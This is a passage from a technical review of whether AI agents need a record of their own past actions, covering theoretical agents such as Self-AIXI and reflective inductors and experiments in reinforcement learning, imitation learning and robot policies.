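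The condition is unusually hard to meet because the actual universe includes the agent. The agent's policy depends on its starting weights, so changing the weights to fit the truth can also change the truth. Meulemans and colleagues get around this with two constructions. One, from earlier work, is the reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the output of programs that may themselves consult it. The other is their own "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that can reason about universes whose agents use the same predictor. They prove that it exists, but the proof does not provide a practical program.

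The theorem also applies only to the actions that the agent takes. An agent that always cooperates with its copy never tests its belief that the copy would defect if the agent defected. Accordingly, Meulemans and colleagues show that such agents approach an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs. Further conditions must hold for the policies to also be best by a standard that all the agents share.

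They also prove that, on average over universes drawn from the coupled starting weights, the coupled model predicts at least as well as a decoupled model with the same separate weights for policies and environments. This advantage is only as reliable as those starting weights. In the prize example, the average is over universes in which an expert chooses, so it doesn't measure how well the model does when it guesses.

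Wyeth doubts that it matters much whether an agent keeps one joint model or two separate ones. If both kinds of agent use every hypothesis that a program with a reflective oracle can express, each model's probability for any history is at least a fixed fraction of the other's. He concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its world, and that an agent with a joint model can learn that it is not. The fixed factor matters little once an agent has plenty of evidence, but it could decide the choice in a game that the agent plays only once against its copy.

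### Which of these agents need a record

Self-AIXI updates its self-model on its past actions at every step, but it can do without a record of them if it breaks ties by a fixed rule. It always takes the action with the highest value, so such a rule makes it deterministic, and it has a percept-only counterpart like any other deterministic agent. The same is true of joint AIXI and of embedded agents that break ties by a fixed rule.

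An agent's record of its own actions matters once the agent randomises, as Wyeth's version of an embedded agent does. It chooses at random between equally good actions, which allows a program with a reflective oracle to compute its policy. Suppose such an agent and its copy choose heads or tails by a shared coin toss that neither can observe. The agent receives a blank percept and then earns 1 for naming the copy's choice. An agent with a record of its own choice is always right if it believes the copies act alike, but has no reason to prefer either answer if it believes their choices are independent. A percept-only agent that has not stored the result of the toss is right half the time, whatever it believes about its copy, because it cannot tell whether the toss came up heads or tails.

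An agent that uses only its percepts cannot represent a rule such as "I usually repeat my last action" unless it can recover that action some other way. An agent that predicts its actions from its full history of percepts and actions can learn this rule even if nobody built it in.

The record can also contain actions the agent did not choose. Wyeth describes an example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation can corrupt its behaviour. Suppose that in one room the robot executes "spill" three times in ten when it chooses "clean". The reward is 1 for cleaning and −5 for spilling, so a visit yields 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8 on average, while staying out yields 0.

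If the history records the executed actions, AIXI learns correctly that cleaning gives a reward of 1 and spilling a reward of −5. But it assumes it will clean next time, so it expects a reward of 1 and keeps going back to the room. An agent that predicts its own actions learns that it spills 30% of the time in that room, and stays out.

A deterministic percept-only agent can also learn to stay out. It recomputes its past choices, finds that it chose "clean" every time and that this choice sometimes loses 5 in that room, and so treats the corruption as part of the environment. Here, an agent with no record of its actions does better than one that has a record of its executed actions and uses them as settings. Wyeth and Hutter's "hardened" version of AIXI also recalculates at every step which actions it originally chose.

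Wyeth sees a trade-off between doing well in the robot example and doing well in the swimmer example. An agent that plans its later actions trusts itself to carry them out, so it crosses the water but keeps returning to the radioactive room. An agent that predicts its later actions can learn to avoid the room, but it may never find out that it would have swum.

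## Experiments that give or withhold past actions

Trained networks often do worse without a record of their past actions, but how much worse varies widely between tasks. In some tasks, the network needs information that only the record supplies. In others, a percept-only agent could succeed, but the network fails without the record because of how it learns. In imitation learning, information about past actions can even make a network perform worse.

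In the reinforcement learning experiments, the training algorithm always receives the agent's actions, because it can't adjust the network without them. The researchers vary only what the network receives as input when it chooses its next action.

### Networks that learn to play slot machines

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained recurrent networks to learn new bandit problems. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from step to step as a memory. Each network practised on a long series of bandit problems with different winning probabilities. After training, its weights stayed fixed, so it could learn about a new set of arms only through its memory. At every step it received its last action and reward.

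Both networks learned well. With 10 arms and 100 rounds, Duan and colleagues' network averaged 83.5 wins, compared with 82.4 for UCB and 49.9 for random play. With 50 arms and 500 rounds, it averaged 438.9 wins, compared with 457.6 for UCB. With two arms and 100 rounds, Wang and colleagues' network had lower regret than both UCB and Thompson sampling.

Wang and colleagues also removed the reward from the input, and the network then did no better than chance. The network therefore needed the reward input, but this result doesn't show whether it also needed its past actions as input. The percepts could not have replaced the action input, because they contained only rewards and the network drew each action at random from its own probabilities. A network without the action input could still have learned in principle by testing the arms on a fixed schedule, since it also received the round number.

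### Atari games with blank screens

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, compared three recurrent versions of DQN on five Atari games. One received only the screens. Another received the screens and past actions as two separate sequences. The third, their own design, received each action paired with the screen that followed it. They trained and tested the networks on the normal games and on a flickering version, in which each screen had a 50% chance of being blank. The table shows average scores over 50 games.

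| Game | Normal, no actions | Normal, paired actions | Flickering, no actions | Flickering, separate actions | Flickering, paired actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 18.3 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| Chopper Command | 1,790 | 1,648 | 1,090 | 1,040 | 1,608 |
| Asteroids | 984 | 1,025 | 871 | 1,033 | 1,040 |
| Double Dunk | −12.8 | −15.2 | −14.4 | −13.0 | −13.0 |
| Frostbite | 2,412 | 2,291 | 674 | 393 | 2,003 |

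In the normal games, where the screens usually show what an action did, the record of past actions made little difference, and the network without it scored higher in three of the five. The network with paired actions beat the one without actions in every flickering game. The gain in Frostbite is much larger than the variation between plays of the game. The gain in Asteroids is 169 points, less than half the standard deviation of the scores with paired actions. These deviations also measure only the variation in repeated play by a trained network, not how much the scores would change if the training were repeated.

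In Frostbite, the network that received past actions as a separate sequence scored even lower than the one without them. Zhu and colleagues' first attempt at pairing actions with screens also did badly. It attached an 18-number code for the action to 3,136 numbers describing the screen, and they had to expand the code to 512 numbers before the network could use it well.

Zhu and colleagues accept that a fixed deterministic policy's actions can be recomputed from the full sequence of observations, but point out that training uses only part of that sequence. Each of their updates uses a ten-step excerpt and starts with an empty memory, so the network lacks the earlier screens that influenced its actions. Nor can the network recompute the agent's random actions, which make up all of its actions at first and never less than 10%. The agent also learns from a store of 400,000 past steps, and earlier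 versions of the network chose many of those actions, so the current version could not recompute them.

These obstacles disappear in testing, when the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Its memory at that step determines this action, so the network without an action input could in principle have carried the action forward in memory. Its low scores in the flickering games therefore show that it failed to learn this under one training method, not that the games require a record.

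### How the network uses the action

In *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026) compared networks with and without an action input, keeping the number of adjustable weights about equal. The research they discuss goes up to 2022, so the experiments are probably older than the date suggests. They supplied the action in several ways, two of which matter most here. An additive network adds the last action to its other inputs when it updates its memory. A multiplicative network has a separate set of weights for each action and updates its memory using the set for the last action.

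One of their tasks requires a record of the agent's last move. An agent moves around a ring of ten positions, only one of which shows a signal. At each step it goes clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability. It has to predict, among other things, whether the signal would appear if it now stepped clockwise. One step after leaving the signal, it is equally likely to be on either side, and both sides look the same. The best possible forecast is therefore 50% unless the agent has a record of its last move, which would let it be certain. More training cannot help, because the moves are random and the percepts do not reveal them. Among the networks that received the action, the multiplicative ones made the smallest errors and the additive ones the largest.

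In another task, a record of past actions makes no difference. An agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a sign shows whether the goal will be to the north or to the south at the far end. The corridor looks the same throughout, so the observations do not reveal the agent's moves, but the agent only has to remember the sign and keep walking east. All the networks had similar median success over 50 runs, though one without an action input did best and varied least between runs.

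Schlegel and colleagues then changed the maze so that the agent has to turn and walk forward. It can read the sign only while facing the wall on the goal's side, and all the other walls look alike. No network without an action input learned this task in 300,000 steps. The additive networks also failed, although they received every action. Only the networks in which the action selected the update rule did well.

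A percept-only agent could solve this maze with a fixed rule:

1. Turn clockwise until the open corridor is ahead, then turn clockwise once more to face the south wall.
2. If the wall shows the sign, the goal is to the south. Otherwise it is to the north.
3. Turn back to the corridor, walk until a wall is ahead, and turn towards the goal.

The rule determines every turn, so the agent can work out from its percepts which way it is facing. The failure therefore came from training. The learners took a random action one time in ten, and each training update used at most 12 past steps.

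The results were less clear in a moon-landing game. Schlegel and colleagues removed the lander's rotation speed from the observations and reduced its tilt to a yes-or-no reading. A record of engine commands could then help the network estimate the rotation. Over 20 runs of 4 million steps each, the multiplicative network learned fastest and reached about 100 points per episode. The network that received no past actions seemed to do slightly worse than the additive one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

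### Searching for the best inputs

Researchers often choose a network's inputs without testing them. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, list 18 earlier designs of recurrent learners, 14 that include past actions and four that use only observations. Ni and colleagues instead treated the inputs as one of several design choices and searched for the best combination on each group of tasks.

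The best combination included past actions for simulated robots with hidden positions or speeds, and for those whose target speed or direction changed between tasks. For robots whose density and friction varied, it used observations alone, although the search also covered past actions. This is surprising, because comparing a command with the resulting movement should help reveal friction.

Two small navigation tasks fit the theory better. In both, the agent observes its own position. In one, only the location of the goal is hidden, and the best network received observations and rewards but no actions. In the other, an invisible wind pushes the agent by a constant amount:

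next position = position + action + wind

If the agent's position shifts 0.10 to the right, the agent could have moved 0.05 with a wind of 0.05, or 0.12 against a wind of 0.02. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the action as well as the positions. The best network for this task received its actions as input.

This is weak evidence, because a winning combination can differ from the others in several ways and each had only four training runs. Ni and colleagues do report scores before and after one change of inputs, but that change adds rewards to a network that already receives its past actions. Adding rewards raised the average score from 982 to 1,345 on a simulated walking robot with hidden speeds. The networks with "observations alone" also lacked rewards, which a percept-only agent would receive.

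### Commands and movements in robots

A difference between a robot's command and the movement that follows can indicate contact. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that handles objects without cameras. Its controller receives its previous command along with the robot's joint positions. If the previous command was to bend the elbow to 40 degrees and the sensor reads 33, something may be pushing back. The controller could not detect this contact from the joint positions alone, because it needs the command to compare them with.

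*Acrobotics* (2025) trained a four-legged robot's controller several times to run a simulated obstacle course, each time replacing one input with zeros. The robot completed 18.65% of the course on average without its previous action, compared with 88.18% without a history of 510 body readings. The reward partly explains this, because it penalises large changes between consecutive actions, and the paper reports that this penalty was crucial. A controller without its last action does not have the information to calculate exactly how large the next change would be. It can only make a rough estimate from the joint readings, which show where the legs are and not the positions the controller commanded.

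A record of past actions is not always valuable, though, even when the reward depends on them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023), agents earned extra reward for action sequences that a computer can compress well, such as repetitive ones. The basic agent chose each action from the current state alone. Giving it a summary of its past actions changed its behaviour only slightly in three tasks. This may be because an agent with a simple rule for each state already produces regular sequences without consulting its past actions.

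*PACE-WM* (2026) tested a world model, a network that predicts what will follow a planned series of actions. The test used 25 pairs of moments from a simulated robot arm. In each pair, the arm looked almost the same in both moments but was moving at different speeds. The researchers gave the model the same future actions for both moments and measured how often it matched each moment to the right future.

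| Record of the past 25 actions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Removed | 50.00% |
| Two actions missing | 87.56% |
| Small random errors in every action | 92.67% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The model used the actions to work out how fast the arm was moving, which the matching images did not show. An earlier image could have supplied the same information. The researchers altered the record only after training, so the result shows how much this model relied on its past actions. A model trained without them might have learned to use something else, as the controllers in *Acrobotics* had the chance to do.

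Other researchers leave actions out on purpose. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a learner that identifies its current task from a history without actions, on the grounds that the changes in state already reflect what the agent did. This is plausible for the paper's robot arms, where a reliable controller moves the hand as instructed, but the reasoning would fail in the task with the invisible wind. Leaving out actions also lets the learner use demonstrations that do not include them.

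### Copying the expert's last action

In imitation learning, a network learns from records of an expert to predict the expert's next action. Giving the network past actions can be harmful because experts tend to keep doing what they were doing.

Suppose an expert driver waits at a red light for 50 steps, then drives for 50 steps after it turns green. Copying the previous action gives the correct next one in 98 of 99 cases. A network that relies on the light but misreads it in 3% of the images is right only about 97% of the time, so training favours copying. When the network drives by itself, however, it copies its own previous action, so if it starts by waiting at the light, it keeps waiting after the light turns green.

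In their 2019 paper *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine give the example of a network that can see the brake light on a car's dashboard. The network learns to brake whenever the light is on, and ignores the pedestrian on the road. They also trained imitators on simple control tasks and Atari games, with and without the previous action in the input, and the imitators that received it did worse.

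In principle, the extra input is harmless if the network learns to ignore it, and a perfect predictor would get the 99th case right from the light. But the record contains only one such case. It also contains no example of a car still waiting ten steps after the light turned green, so it does not show the network how to recover from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning offers some protection, because the network trains on its own runs and a car that never moves earns little reward.

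This differs from the delusion in the prize example, where the expert had information the imitator lacked. Here the imitator can see the light, but copying is an easier way to predict the expert.

Withholding the record of actions does not reliably solve the problem, because percepts can reveal the same information. The dashboard light is a percept, and two successive images can show whether a car was accelerating. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), Wen and colleagues gave imitators only a history of observations, and the imitators still learned to repeat the previous action, which the paper calls the copycat problem.

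Their remedy is to train two networks against each other. One is trained to recover the expert's previous action from the imitator's internal representation of the observations. The other, the imitator, is trained to make this difficult while still predicting the next action. On six simulated control tasks, this greatly reduced copying and did better than some methods that let the imitator practise in the environment. With camera images, the improvement was not significant.

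*BPP* (2026) describes other remedies. Researchers have given more weight in training to moments when the expert's action changes, such as when the light turns green, and have limited how much information about past actions can pass through the network. Besides copying past actions, a network given a long history can rely on other patterns that just happen to match the expert's actions in the training data. According to *BPP*, adding past observations often makes robot imitators worse, and most of the best-performing ones use only the current observation.

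### Robot policies with long histories

Newer imitators can have the opposite problem of relying too little on their previous actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) compares how strongly a robot's actions depend on its previous actions with how strongly the expert's do. A ratio above 1 means the robot relies on its previous actions more than the expert does, as a copycat would. Modern diffusion policies had ratios well below 1, even when they received long histories of observations.

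A diffusion policy produces actions by starting from random numbers and gradually refining them. It is therefore a stochastic agent, and it can matter if its actions depend only weakly on its past actions. Suppose half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. If the policy makes a new random choice before the robot's position shows which side it picked, it may switch sides, like the percept-only agent that tosses a new coin at each step.

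As a remedy, the paper trains the network to predict past actions along with future ones, so the network has to work out from its observations what the robot has just done. Wen and colleagues instead train their network to discard information about past actions. Both remedies can be right, because they correct opposite errors. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) also considers networks that predict past actions, and aims to extend their histories to 80 observations.

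Whether memory helps a robot can depend on what the memory stores. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared memories for tasks where the current view does not show everything the robot needs. The robot succeeded 46.7% of the time with no stored history, 62.9% with six stored entries of visual information, and only 42.5% when the memory stored readings of its own body instead. Those readings show roughly how the robot moved but do not record its commands, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of past actions. It does suggest that a history of the robot's own movements was a poor substitute for images in these tasks.

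A short history can also be worse than none. On tasks that require repetition, success fell from 46.4% with no history to 44.2% with two stored entries, then rose to 61.6% with six. A robot that has to push a button four times needs a memory that covers all the earlier pushes, unless it keeps a count.

*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) points out that altering a robot's history can change its next action in ways unrelated to the task, so a change alone does not show that the robot uses its history properly. The researchers therefore replaced a robot's stored history with one from a run that had the opposite target, and left its current input unchanged. The robot's later behaviour shifted towards the wrong target, so it was using what the history contained. In a separate test, they damaged the memory and then restored it to see whether success recovered. Such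 tests could also be applied to a record of past actions, to distinguish a network that needs the record from one that merely reacts to it.
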